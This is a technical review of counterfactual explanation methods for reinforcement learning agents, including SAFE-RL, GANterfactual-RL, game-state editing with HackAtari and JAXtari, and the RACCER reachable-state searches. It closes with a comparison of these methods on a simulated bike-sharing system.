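The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two arrays pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel by 100 grey levels adds 10 to the penalty if its saliency is 0.9 and 90 if its saliency is 0.1. The penalty uses the same saliency map for all four frames. The method can still change pixels with low saliency if this reduces the other losses by more than it adds to the penalty.

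The generator also predicts the saliency map of its own altered frames, and a prediction loss compares this prediction with the map that Eigen-CAM computes for them. The classification loss, −log π(a′ | s′), uses the actual agent instead of a discriminator that imitates it. The reconstruction loss again comes from translating the frames to the counterfactual action and back.

The printed total for the generator appears to contain two errors. It omits the reconstruction loss, although the paper describes this loss as part of the training and gives it a weight of 10. It also subtracts the adversarial loss, L_adv = −E[D(s′)]. A generator that minimised this total would learn to draw frames the discriminator recognises as fake. A version consistent with the description is

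$$L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}L_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}L_{rec} + \lambda_{fuse}L_{fuse} + \lambda_{pred}L_{pred}$$

with λ_rec = 10 and the other weights equal to 1. The discriminator's printed loss has a similar problem. It subtracts the gradient penalty from a quantity that the discriminator minimises, which would reward the steep slopes that the penalty should prevent. Training would be unlikely to succeed with these signs, so they are probably misprints, but anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check the published code.

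### What the restriction achieved

Samadi and colleagues compared SAFE-RL with CSE and GANterfactual-RL in two driving simulations and three Atari games, each with three agents trained by different algorithms. Sparsity here means the share of pixels changed, so lower is better. The ranges below cover the three agents.

| Environment | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Validity: SAFE-RL | Pixels changed: GANterfactual-RL | Pixels changed: SAFE-RL |
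|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 74–78% | 99–100% | 59–80% | 49–58% |
| Roundabout | 28–82% | 60–100% | 100% | 45–48% |
| Pong | 66–85% | 94–100% | 57–82% | 56–61% |
| Space Invaders | 30–35% | 46–57% | 20–24% | 14–20% |
| Ms Pacman | 25–41% | 39–43% | 72–74% | 56–57% |

SAFE-RL has higher validity and changes fewer pixels for every agent in every environment. The gain in validity is large for driving and Pong but small for two of the three Ms Pacman agents. In Pong, more than half of the pixels still change, although moving the ball or a paddle would change only a small part of the screen, so most of the changed pixels must lie elsewhere. The mean change is small enough that many of these edits are probably invisible. We can't tell from the number of changed pixels whether the visible part of the edit is a single object.

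The proximity scores here measure the mean change and should be low. GANterfactual-RL scores between 0.9 and 5.7 everywhere except in the roundabout, where it scores 0.006 to 0.073 even though it changes every pixel. Such small values don't fit Samadi and colleagues' description of those pictures, in which vehicles fade or move off the road. Perhaps they computed the roundabout scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others on a scale from 0 to 255.

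CSE reached a validity of 71% to 100% in the four environments where its training converged, whereas Huber and colleagues had measured 17% to 28%. The agents and settings were different, and the two teams may have counted successes differently. Samadi and colleagues believe that users of CSE cannot specify the counterfactual action, so they may have counted any change of action as a success. They also report that CSE overfitted in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, where it changed the agent's decision in the test cases but produced repeated scenes. Validity can therefore be perfect even if a method gives the same few scenes for every query and explains nothing about the query.

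For one highway agent, the team switched the new losses on and off:

| Penalty on non-salient pixels | Saliency prediction loss | Validity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 77% | 78% |
| Off | On | 95% | 77% |
| On | Off | 81% | 55% |
| On | On | 100% | 58% |

The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in changed pixels, and the prediction loss accounts for most of the gain in validity. With both turned off, the generator still trains against the actual agent, but its validity is only slightly above the 74% that GANterfactual-RL reaches for the same agent, so access to the agent's response doesn't seem to be enough to raise validity much.

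The example images look more sensible than the figures for changed pixels suggest. To make one highway agent move right instead of keeping its lane, SAFE-RL adds a vehicle directly ahead of it, while GANterfactual-RL moves another vehicle off the road. For a Pong agent, SAFE-RL places a new ball closer to the agent's paddle, while CSE draws two paddles, fades the ball and alters the score. These are a few selected frames, and the team did not test whether people understand them better. It bases that argument on earlier user studies and the smaller number of changes.

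### When the saliency map points to the wrong cause

SAFE-RL depends on the saliency map marking the parts of the picture that matter to the agent's decision. If the map misses an important object, the penalty discourages the generator from changing it. The generator may then find another edit that switches the action, and the viewer will probably think that edit shows why the agent chose its original action.

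Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested conclusions that people draw from saliency maps. They first collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then formed their own hypotheses from saliency maps and tested them by changing the games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and skilled agents open a tunnel through the wall to reach the top layers. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, so researchers have concluded that agents aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the pattern. Instead, it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well did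 not restore the highlight.

The maze game Amidar gave a different result. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. When the team reset the score, froze it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent earned less reward, so the score did affect its play. But the size of the loss varied between the changes, while the score's saliency stayed almost the same. The map correctly marked the score as relevant but did not show how the agent used it.

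Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the saliency maps. These results did not support the impression that enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, which would fit an agent that had learned to avoid nearby enemies.

These experiments don't prove that edits in salient areas are wrong. They measured changes in saliency, and in the score experiment also reward, but not changes in the chosen action. They covered only two games and one training algorithm, and Eigen-CAM was not among the three types of map. SAFE-RL also checks its edits against the agent. But a valid edit in a salient area shows only that this edit can change the decision, not that the agent was using the object there as a viewer would assume.

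*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pong agent whose importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sound play. Earlier experiments had shown that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. The game makes that paddle follow the ball, so their heights nearly always match. A saliency penalty would therefore allow changes to all three objects. A generator that also has to match the recordings would tend to move the ball and the opponent's paddle together, so the viewer still couldn't tell which one the agent follows.

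### Editing the game instead of the picture

A tester who can change the game itself can easily tell the two explanations apart. For example, if the agent moves up in a Pong frame, the tester could have the game redraw that frame with only the ball lower, then with only the opponent's paddle lower. If the agent switches to moving down in the second picture but not in the first, it is following the paddle.

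Atrey and colleagues make such edits with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that expose variables such as each enemy's position. They describe a chain in which the game's internal state determines the picture and the picture determines the agent's output. Blurring or repainting pixels interferes with the link between state and picture and can produce images for which the agent's network has no well-defined response. If the tester changes the internal state instead, the game draws the altered picture with the same code it uses for any other frame.

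Object edits are easy to describe because each variable belongs to something a player knows. A log can record that the second ghost moved six squares to the left, while comparing two generated images gives only a pattern of changed pixels that a person has to interpret. Singh and colleagues asked participants in their study to name an object and say what had happened to it, for example that it was removed or blocked, and an object edit supplies that description directly.

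The changes are also usually visible, because the game draws an object in its normal colours or not at all. The small number of adjustable values helps too. The faint edit to the linear agent worked because 25,600 tiny changes added up, but a ghost's position is only two numbers, so a search cannot spread its effect over thousands of pixels.

But an object edit can still be too small to notice. Blüml and colleagues shift the protective shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, and note that people often miss the change. A tester can prevent this by requiring an object to move by at least its own width.

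For the Pacman specification, such a search needs no trained generator. If each of four ghosts can occupy 150 positions in the maze, moving one ghost gives 4 × 149 = 596 candidates, few enough to run the agent on all of them. The tester keeps those in which the agent goes right and ranks them by how far the ghost moved. If there are none, the tester knows that moving a single ghost can't change the decision, whereas a generator that fails may have missed a state that works. Moving two ghosts gives 6 × 149², or 133,206, candidates, so more complex edits soon require a selective search.

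The edit has to be consistent across all four frames that the agent reads. One way to do this is to return the game to the oldest frame, move the ghost and replay the agent's recorded actions. The game then draws a consistent sequence, but the ghost keeps moving by its own rules and may not end up where the tester wanted it. The other way is to shift the ghost's recorded path in all four frames, which can take it through a wall.

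An edit may also change more than the tester intended. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for such interventions. Teleporting the player's figure, for example, changes its distance from every enemy and pill at once. If the agent then acts differently, the tester can't attribute the difference to one of those distances without further edits.

### What access the edits require

The original Atari games are closed programs, so their rules are hard to edit. HackAtari, the system by Blüml and colleagues, changes values in a game's working memory while the game runs. To stop the opponent's paddle in Pong from following the ball, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball approaches the agent, the program overwrites the paddle's height with its previous value. HackAtari contains more than 224 variations across over 33 games.

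Most of these variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, yet the agents usually did worse. Even IMPALA, which coped best of the algorithms working from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved in 13 of the 15. Such results expose a dependence that a tester might otherwise miss. But the results are for whole games, so the tester still has to edit single states to find out which decisions the dependence affects.

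Some features, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo, are not in the working memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that a user can change sprites, rules and rewards in the source code. A user can also move or hide an object between game steps. The rewritten games run in parallel on a graphics processor at no less than a million steps per second across the 15 benchmark games, so checking even the 133,206 candidates with two moved ghosts should be feasible.

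Delfosse and colleagues warn that policies can't be transferred directly between simulators because of small differences in implementation, so a tester should use an agent trained in the rewritten version of the game. They also don't guarantee that every rare event matches the original. A game may contain variables that never appear on the screen, such as the counter that determines when an enemy returns. If someone deletes an enemy without adjusting its counter, the picture looks normal but the game may continue unexpectedly. This matters if the tester lets the game run on, though not to an agent that reacts only to the current frames.

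Atrey and colleagues advise against repeated interventions on agents with memory, because these agents may retain information from earlier edits. Restoring the agent's memory before each test would avoid this, but an edited scene may then contradict that memory.

### Robots and real roads

A program can compute what a physical robot's sensors would measure if an object were present, even though the robot has no game state to rewrite. Remman and Lekkas (2025) do this in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* for a small wheeled robot that learned to drive to a goal. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. They first applied DiCE, a general method for finding counterfactuals, to the individual distances. The result looked like noise, because neighbouring beams usually hit the same object,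 so their distances should change together.

Their own method places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot. Six numbers describe each shape: one for its type, three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. The program calculates the distance at which each laser beam would hit a shape and combines these distances with the real scan. In one version it keeps the shorter distance for each beam, which shows what would happen if someone put the objects in the room. In the other version the virtual distances take priority, so a virtual object can also replace a nearer wall.

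A genetic algorithm searches for suitable shapes, starting with 100 random arrangements. It scores them, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats these steps for up to 100 generations. It rejects any arrangement that places an obstacle too close to the sensor, however well the robot's response fits the request. The score should reward small changes to the scan, but the printed formula contains two minus signs that cancel out, so it rewards large ones.

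In one test, the robot drove forward between two walls with the goal straight ahead, and Remman and Lekkas asked what would make it reverse. They judged the counterfactual from their method to be a realistic environment and the one from DiCE to be noisy. They also used cardboard boxes to recreate counterfactuals in a large room. This lets a tester watch the real robot respond to the change, which few other methods allow.

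Recorded street scenes have to be changed by editing the images instead of using a simulator. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time from driving images and fills the gap with realistic background. It avoids black patches and blurring because a driving network might react to the unnatural area rather than to the missing object. *Beyond the Leaderboard* also runs a detector on every edited frame to check that the pedestrian is gone. The edits in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* concern traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs, so each has an obvious name.

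A detector can confirm that a pedestrian has been removed from an image, but the edit may leave a shadow or smudge that affects the network. As a control, a tester could use the same editor to refill a pedestrian-sized patch of empty pavement. If the network's plan shifts as much as it did when the pedestrian was removed, the editing itself may be responsible.

Even a perfect object edit does not show how the altered situation could come about. For example, writing a new value into the game's memory can restore an eaten pill, which Pacman cannot do through any action.

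## Searching for states the agent can reach

A search can start from a state that occurred in the game, try sequences of actions in a simulator, and look for a resulting state in which the agent chooses the counterfactual action. Because this search changes the game only by taking actions, it can't, for example, put an eaten pill back. Each state it finds was produced by the simulator, so it is possible and comes with a path that leads to it.

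In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) described what they believe is the first method of this kind for explaining agents. The latest version, in Gajcin's thesis, has three algorithms. RACCER-HTS, the original method, uses a heuristic tree search. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind use an evolutionary algorithm to search the agent's future and past respectively. All three need a simulator, the agent's response to any state, and an estimate of how likely the agent is to take each action, but not the network's weights.

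### Scoring the path

RACCER-HTS looks for the sequence of actions A, starting from the query state x, that has the lowest loss

$$L(x,A,a') = \alpha\,TD + \beta\,(1-F) + \gamma\,(1-St)$$

and ends in a state where the agent chooses the counterfactual action a′. TD measures how hard the state is to reach, as the number of actions divided by the largest number allowed. St is the certainty of outcome, estimated as the share of simulated runs of A that end in a state where the agent chooses a′. The 2024 paper calls the first term reachability and the last one stochastic uncertainty. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts, and the thesis sets all three to 1.

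F is fidelity, the average probability that the agent itself would take the actions on the path. The formula in the thesis adds up the probabilities along each run and divides only by the number of runs. Three actions with a probability of 0.5 each would then score 1.5, although fidelity should lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by the number of actions as well gives the average that the text describes:

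$$F = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{T\in P}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x_j,a_j)\in T} P[\pi(x_j)=a_j]$$

P is the set of simulated runs, and |T| is the number of actions in run T.

The agents in the thesis are deep Q-networks, which estimate a value for every action and take the action with the highest value. They don't produce action probabilities, so Gajcin derives them from the values with the softmax function. If two actions have values of 8 and 6, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Dividing every reward by ten would change the values to 0.8 and 0.6 and the probabilities to 55% and 45%, even though the agent would behave the same. Fidelity scores for such agents are therefore comparable only within one environment with one reward scale.

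### A choice between three states

An agent moves right in a small grid with permanent walls and icy patches, and a person asks why it did not move up. Suppose there are three states in which it would have moved up:

- The agent is on the same square, but the wall above it is missing. This state changes only one feature.
- The agent is two moves away across ice, where each move succeeds with a probability of 0.5.
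- The agent is three moves away over mostly dry ground, where each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9.

A search for the state with the closest features would return the one without the wall, but RACCER's search never reaches that state, whatever the weights, because no action removes a wall.

If the path works only when every move succeeds, the two-move path has a certainty of 0.5² = 0.25 and the three-move path has 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. With at most five actions allowed, as in the thesis, their distances are 0.4 and 0.6. If both paths have the same fidelity, that term can be left out, and the losses are

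$$L_{two} = 0.4\,\alpha + 0.75\,\gamma, \qquad L_{three} = 0.6\,\alpha + 0.27\,\gamma$$

| Weight on distance (α) | Weight on certainty (γ) | Loss, two moves | Loss, three moves | Chosen state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.87 | Three moves away |
| 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.47 | Three moves away |
| 3 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.07 | Two moves away |

The choice changes when α is about 2.4 times γ. Fidelity can also change it. If the agent would take the two-move path with an average probability of 0.5 and the three-move path with 0.1, the losses with all weights at 1 become 1.65 and 1.77, so the search selects the state two moves away.

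The maximum path length also acts as a weight, because each path's length is divided by it. In 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic allowed up to 20 actions. Dividing by 20 instead of 5 shrinks the distances to 0.1 and 0.15, and α would have to be about 9.6 times γ before the search preferred the shorter path. If the limit is raised to find more states, α has to rise in proportion to keep the same balance.

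RACCER also calculates certainty for a sequence of moves fixed in advance, but a person or an agent that slips on the ice can try again. With five attempts in total, the chance of completing the two moves rises from 25% to 81%, and the chance of completing the three moves from 73% to 99%. The measure therefore underestimates the chance of success on paths where a failed step does no harm.

### Growing a tree of possible futures

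Trying every sequence quickly becomes too slow, so RACCER-HTS builds a tree from the query state and searches mostly the promising branches. In each round, the algorithm follows the tree to a state it has not yet expanded and tries every available action there. An action can have several outcomes, so the algorithm samples some of them and adds each as a separate state. It then runs the path from the query state to each new state ten times, computes the loss, and uses it to update the averages of all the branches between that state and the root.

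To decide which branch to follow, it uses a rule called UCT, which is common in game-playing programs:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left\{ Q(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\}$$

N(n) is the number of visits to state n, and N(n,a) is the number of times the search tried action a there. Q(n,a) is the average loss of the states that follow that action, not the agent's own estimate of value. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and C sets the weight of this term.

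The printed rule picks the branch with the highest Q, but Q measures loss, which the search should minimize, so Q should have a minus sign. Suppose the search has visited a state 20 times, and has tried "left" 15 times with an average loss of 0.8 and "up" twice with an average loss of 1.2. With C = 1 and the corrected sign, "left" scores −0.8 + 0.45 = −0.35 and "up" scores −1.2 + 1.22 = 0.02. The search tries "up" next, because two attempts are too few to rule it out.

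The 2024 paper has the reverse problem. It lists all the weights as −1, so the UCT rule works as printed, but the last step selects the worst state because it picks the lowest loss. Anyone reproducing the method should check the signs in the published code.

After 300 rounds, the algorithm gives every state in the tree to the agent and discards those in which the agent doesn't choose the counterfactual action. It returns the remaining state with the lowest loss, or nothing if no states remain. Because this check uses the agent itself rather than a network that imitates it, any state returned is valid.

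The certainty estimate is less reliable because it rests on only ten runs. A path with a 50% chance of success will succeed in at least eight of ten runs about 5% of the time. A search that scores hundreds of paths and favours the highest estimates will therefore tend to pick some that were just lucky. Running the selected path another 100 times would give a fairer estimate to show the user.

### Searching the future and the past

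Gajcin developed RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind because RACCER-HTS is slow, searches only forward in time, and produces a single answer that depends on weights that there is no clear way to choose. Both newer algorithms use NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that handles several objectives without adding them up.

Like the genetic algorithm that placed virtual obstacles around the robot, this method repeatedly combines and randomly alters its best candidates, which here are 24 action sequences. It runs each sequence ten times to estimate its distance, fidelity and certainty, and stores every state it reaches in which the agent chooses the counterfactual action. It then keeps the best 24 of the old and new sequences and repeats this for 25 generations.

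The algorithm uses dominance to decide which sequences are best. One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the icy grid, the two-move path is shorter and the three-move path is more certain, so neither dominates and the algorithm keeps both. It would drop a four-move path with a certainty of 0.6 and the same fidelity, because the three-move path is both shorter and more certain. If too many sequences are equally good in this sense, NSGA-II prefers those whose scores differ most from the others. At the end, the user sees all the stored states that no other stored state dominates.

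A stored state gets the scores of the sequence that led to it, so you can't tell from the scores whether the state was a rare result, like the full recovery in Gajcin's medical example. Storing how often each state occurred would fix this without extra computation.

RACCER-Advance starts its sequences from the query state. RACCER-Rewind returns the simulator to a state five steps earlier and tries different actions from there. For a farming agent that decides to water a tomato plant today, Advance might show that if the agent watered heavily now, it would not water the plant two days from now. Rewind might show that if the agent had given the plant more water three days ago, it would not have watered it today.

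Each of Rewind's runs also draws new chance events, so the resulting field may be wetter because of the earlier watering or because of simulated rain. A useful control is to repeat the original actions from the same starting point, also with new chance events. If the agent chooses the counterfactual action in 40% of these runs and in 50% after the altered actions, the altered actions explain little of the change in the agent's choice.

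### Results against GANterfactual-RL

Gajcin tested the algorithms in four environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal and moves off icy squares only half the time. In the stochastic gridworld, it has to shoot a dragon, but trees and walls can grow back in its way. The other two are a highway simulation and a farm simulation. The table gives averages, with distances converted from shares of the five-action limit to numbers of actions. Coverage is the share of questions for which the method found an answer.

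| Environment | Method | Actions needed | Certainty | Coverage | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | HTS | 1.9 | 0.50 | 80% | 27 |
| Frozen Lake | Advance | 3.1 | 0.59 | 81% | 3 |
| Frozen Lake | Rewind | 2.3 | 0.62 | 71% | 3 |
| Gridworld | HTS | 1.9 | 0.58 | 85% | 44 |
| Gridworld | Advance | 2.1 | 0.55 | 80% | 6 |
| Gridworld | Rewind | 2.4 | 0.51 | 74% | 7 |
| Highway | Advance | 1.5 | 0.81 | 100% | 497 |
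| Highway | Rewind | 1.1 | 0.80 | 100% | 452 |
| Farm | Advance | 3.2 | 0.28 | 32% | 99 |
| Farm | Rewind | 2.0 | 0.25 | 35% | 84 |

The states are close in time, but the paths to them are not very certain. On the farm, following the path leads to the counterfactual action in only about a quarter of the runs. Fidelity is low everywhere, at most 0.32. Gajcin expected this because reaching a state where the agent decides differently often requires actions it would not choose.

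The evolutionary variants are much faster than the tree search, partly because they try fewer paths. In the six-action gridworld, 300 rounds of the tree search add at least about 1,800 states, while 25 generations of 24 sequences produce only 600 sequences. Advance and Rewind can also give several answers per question, ranging from fewer than two on the farm to between eight and ten in Frozen Lake.

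The baseline for all these tests was GANterfactual-RL, the image translator by Huber and colleagues, adapted to states that consist of feature values. To test whether the states it generated were reachable, Gajcin ran a genetic search for a path to each one. The search found a path in fewer than 5% of cases in the two grid environments and was not feasible in larger ones. If the search used the same five-action limit, it would also have missed states more than five actions away, but there were too many failures for this to explain most of them.

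In Frozen Lake, a plausible state can still be unreachable. Every state that contains the agent counts as realistic, so GANterfactual-RL scores 100% for realism. But no action can move the goal or the ice, so if a generator changes either, the agent can never reach the resulting state from its current one. Only 32% of the baseline's states obeyed the rules in the gridworld, and 50% did in the farm environment. RACCER's states always obey the rules because the simulator enforces them.

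RACCER also changed fewer features in the 2024 tests, which was less predictable. It changed 11% of features in the gridworld, compared with 19% for GANterfactual-RL, and 14% in Frozen Lake, compared with 61%. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that GANterfactual-RL does badly because it was designed for images. In the thesis it was trained for 3,000 steps, whereas Huber and colleagues trained theirs for 200,000, though on far larger inputs. Its results also vary a lot between the two publications. In the 2024 tests, 76% of its gridworld states were realistic. A better-tuned generator might close part of the gap in realism, but nothing in its training would steer it towards reachable states.

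The comparison of distance, fidelity and certainty favours RACCER because RACCER optimises exactly these measures. In 2024, each state that the baseline produced but the search could not reach also received the worst possible score, while RACCER's own failures were left out of its averages.

Many of RACCER's failures are informative, though, because they occur when a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. In 2024 it found no answer for 123 of 500 gridworld questions, and 80 of these were about such actions. For example, the agent has no reason to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. The other 43, or 8.6% of all questions, were real failures. In Frozen Lake, 72 of 77 failures were also for actions a well-trained agent would never take, leaving 5 real failures in 400 questions, or 1.25% (the paper prints 0.0125%). A generator would produce an image for the impossible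 questions too, and the user would have to discover that it was wrong.

Gajcin and Dusparic also expected RACCER to suit poorly trained agents better than the baseline, because an erratic agent gives a generator confusing groups of states to learn from. In the 2024 results, the baseline got worse for agents with a tenth of the usual training, and its validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.20. But RACCER's coverage there also fell, from 81% to 44%. In the thesis, RACCER's coverage in Frozen Lake rose for the undertrained agent, and the share of the baseline's gridworld states that were realistic rose from 32% to 54%. Gajcin concludes that poor training does not necessarily harm the baseline. Still, people who saw RACCER-HTS's states predicted a gridworld agent's actions somewhat better than people who saw the baseline's.

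### Showing the actions instead of the state

RACCER uses the path to find a state, while other methods present the path itself as the explanation, usually to show how the agent could have avoided a bad outcome.

*ACTER* (2024), by the same two researchers as RACCER, starts from the actions that led to a failure and uses NSGA-II to look for alternative sequences that prevent it. It favors sequences that change little and work with high certainty, and gives the user several different ones. Like RACCER, it estimates certainty from simulated runs with new chance events. This estimate measures how often an alternative would work in general, which is what someone needs to know to avoid the next failure.

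Someone investigating a past failure may want to know whether the alternative would have worked on that occasion, with the same luck. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, answer this with a structural causal model, which describes each event as the result of its causes and a separate random influence. Theirs determines the next state as

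$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\bigl[\log P(s \mid s_t, a_t) + g_s\bigr]$$

Each possible next state s gets a random number g_s from the Gumbel distribution. The method adds g_s to the log of the state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. The method then works out which random numbers are compatible with what happened and reuses them with the other action.

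Suppose a treatment that works half the time failed for a patient, and a second treatment works 60% of the time. If the chance events are drawn again, the second treatment has a 60% probability of success. With two possible outcomes, the model is equivalent to drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for the occasion, where a treatment works if the number is below its success rate. The first treatment's failure shows that the number was above 0.5, so the second would have worked only if the number was between 0.5 and 0.6. That is a fifth of the remaining range, so the second treatment's probability of success on this occasion is 20%.

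The user has to accept this model of chance without being able to test it. Assuming instead that luck with one treatment is independent of luck with the other would change the answer to 60%. Both models fit any records equally well, because nobody sees the results of both treatments on the same occasion.

The user sets the maximum number of actions that may differ from the original ones. The algorithm then uses dynamic programming to work backwards through time, computing the best continuation for each state and number of changes left. Given the model, this finds the optimal alternative however the chance events could have turned out. The method needs known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, so it can't be used on raw game images. The team tested it on synthetic data and on records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

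A limit on the number of changed actions is of little use if actions are continuous. An insulin dose can change by any amount, so tiny changes to every dose would use up the limit while hardly affecting the treatment. RACCER also handles only discrete actions, because hardly any state makes an agent choose an exact value such as 4.37 units. Gajcin suggests accepting a range of values instead.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) look for a sequence of actions that improves the outcome while deviating as little as possible from the original actions. The user can also require the sequence to follow a fixed policy in certain states, for instance where a doctor's rule prescribes the dose. They tested the method on simulated diabetes control and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. As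 with pixels, minimising a squared distance favours many small changes, here slightly less insulin at every meal. Minimising the sum of absolute changes may instead put the whole reduction at lunch, which is easier for a patient to notice and remember.

All three methods explain an outcome, but they don't necessarily show what the agent responds to. A sequence that saves the spacecraft may consist of actions the agent would never choose. To get a counterfactual state from such a sequence, a tester can run the agent on each state along the new path and look for one where the agent chooses the counterfactual action.

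### What the search costs

All this requires a simulator that can return to a given state as often as needed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* describes adding this ability to a simulated bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between stations. The team had to write a function that sets the simulator to any intermediate state. They also had to make sure the agent receives its input in the same format after a reset as during training. Otherwise the agent might change its action because of the format, and the search would report a counterfactual that has nothing to do with the bikes.

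A physical robot or a hospital patient can't be reset, so Gajcin proposes learning a model of the environment from recordings, which would also make the search faster. The guarantee of reachability would then apply only to the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a door opens, the search will find paths through that door.

Search time depends mainly on how long the simulator takes to run. A simulated run on the highway took more than 4,000 times as long as one in Frozen Lake, and a single RACCER-HTS explanation for the highway or the farm could take an hour. The faster variants took seven or eight minutes on the highway, and all three methods took between half a minute and just over three minutes on bike sharing. These times are acceptable for a tester who leaves the search running overnight, but not for a passenger who wants to know why the car just changed lanes. Gajcin suggests starting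 the evolutionary search from answers to earlier questions about similar states.

Reachable states can also differ from the query state in many features. In the bike-sharing system, 31% of the 38 features changed with RACCER-HTS (about 12), compared with 57% with Advance and 59% with Rewind (about 22 each). Every action moves the clock forward, and demand and stocks at the stations change with it. A viewer who sees 22 new numbers can hardly tell which ones made the agent send bikes elsewhere. A tester can reset the changed features to their original values one at a time and note which resets reverse the agent's decision. The resulting states may be impossible, so the tester should use them only to choose which features to highlight in the reachable state.

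In games with a high frame rate, preferring short paths can produce states that look almost the same as the query state. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and agents usually repeat each action for four frames. Five actions therefore cover a third of a second, in which a ghost barely moves. The tester can check perceptibility when checking validity. If no state within five actions passes both checks, the tester has to allow longer paths, which slows the search.

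## Comparing methods on one agent

A tester who has both a simulator and recordings can either search for reachable states or train a generator. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, by Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, compares the two approaches on the same agent. Their Python library, EARL (Explanations using Alternative Realities for Reinforcement Learning), contains the three RACCER searches and a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to numeric states. A small adapter gives each method the same way to get an agent's action, so a user can change the agent without rewriting the methods.

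### The bike-sharing task

The agent manages a simulated bike-sharing system with five docking stations. Station 1 is balanced, stations 2 and 5 receive more bikes than they lend, and stations 3 and 4 often run out. At each step the agent receives 38 features, including the weather, the type of day, and each station's bikes, capacity and shortages. It chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten, which gives 250 possible actions (5 × 5 × 10).

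The agent loses 100 points for each shortage and 0.01 points for each bike it moves. Moving ten bikes therefore loses 0.1 points, which raises the agent's expected score overall if the move has more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing a shortage. The team trained the agent with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and the agent learned to send bikes mainly from station 2 to station 4.

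The five stations match one of the "toy" layouts in the simulator's documentation, MARO's *Bike Repositioning (Citi Bike)*, although the team calls this a real-world scenario. The toy layouts are for debugging and use artificial demand. This one has about 16,000 trip requests a week, while the layouts based on New York's trip records have up to about 380,000. A network of 100 stations would also have 100,000 possible actions instead of 250. The results below therefore apply mainly to small systems.

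For the comparison, the team selected 100 of the 306 states the agent encountered, all with a large difference between its best and worst actions. Decisions matter most in these states, but the agent's choices may also be harder to change there, so a tester interested in routine decisions should add a random sample.

The team accepted any change of action as a counterfactual. Sending seven bikes instead of eight from station 2 to station 4 would count, although one bike makes little difference to the agent's reward. An operator would learn more from a state in which the agent chooses a different station, and can ask for one by requiring the source or destination to change.

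The RACCER searches also rely on the team's function for resetting the simulator. Restoring the number of bikes at each station may not be enough, because some bikes are still on trips or in transfers. A tester can check the reset by returning to a recorded state, repeating the recorded action with the same random events, and comparing the next state with the recorded one.

### What the four methods produced

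All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the queries.

| Method | States that pass the rules | Features changed | Proximity | Training time | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | 0.567 | 50,000 s | under 0.001 s |
| RACCER-HTS (tree search) | 100% | 31% | 0.557 | none | 191.2 s |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 0.567 | none | 34.8 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 0.560 | none | 70.7 s |

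Neither coverage nor proximity distinguishes the methods. The paper marks higher proximity as better and describes RACCER as slightly ahead, but RACCER's tree search has the lowest score, so either the marking or the description must be wrong. The scores differ by only 0.01, so the error should not affect anyone's choice of method.

The methods differ most clearly in rule violations, the number of features changed, and time. GANterfactual-RL changes about 26 of the 38 features, while the tree search changes about 12. GANterfactual-RL's pass rate is 82%, with a standard error of about four percentage points, so the chance selection of queries cannot explain why it falls short of 100%.

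The set-up can change the pass rate much more. In an earlier test by Gajcin on the same bike task, with the same rules, only 39% of GANterfactual-RL's states passed. She had requested a specific counterfactual action, chosen from the four the agent used most, which is harder to achieve than any change of action. The reward was also different. Testers should therefore measure the pass rate on their own agent instead of relying on either figure.

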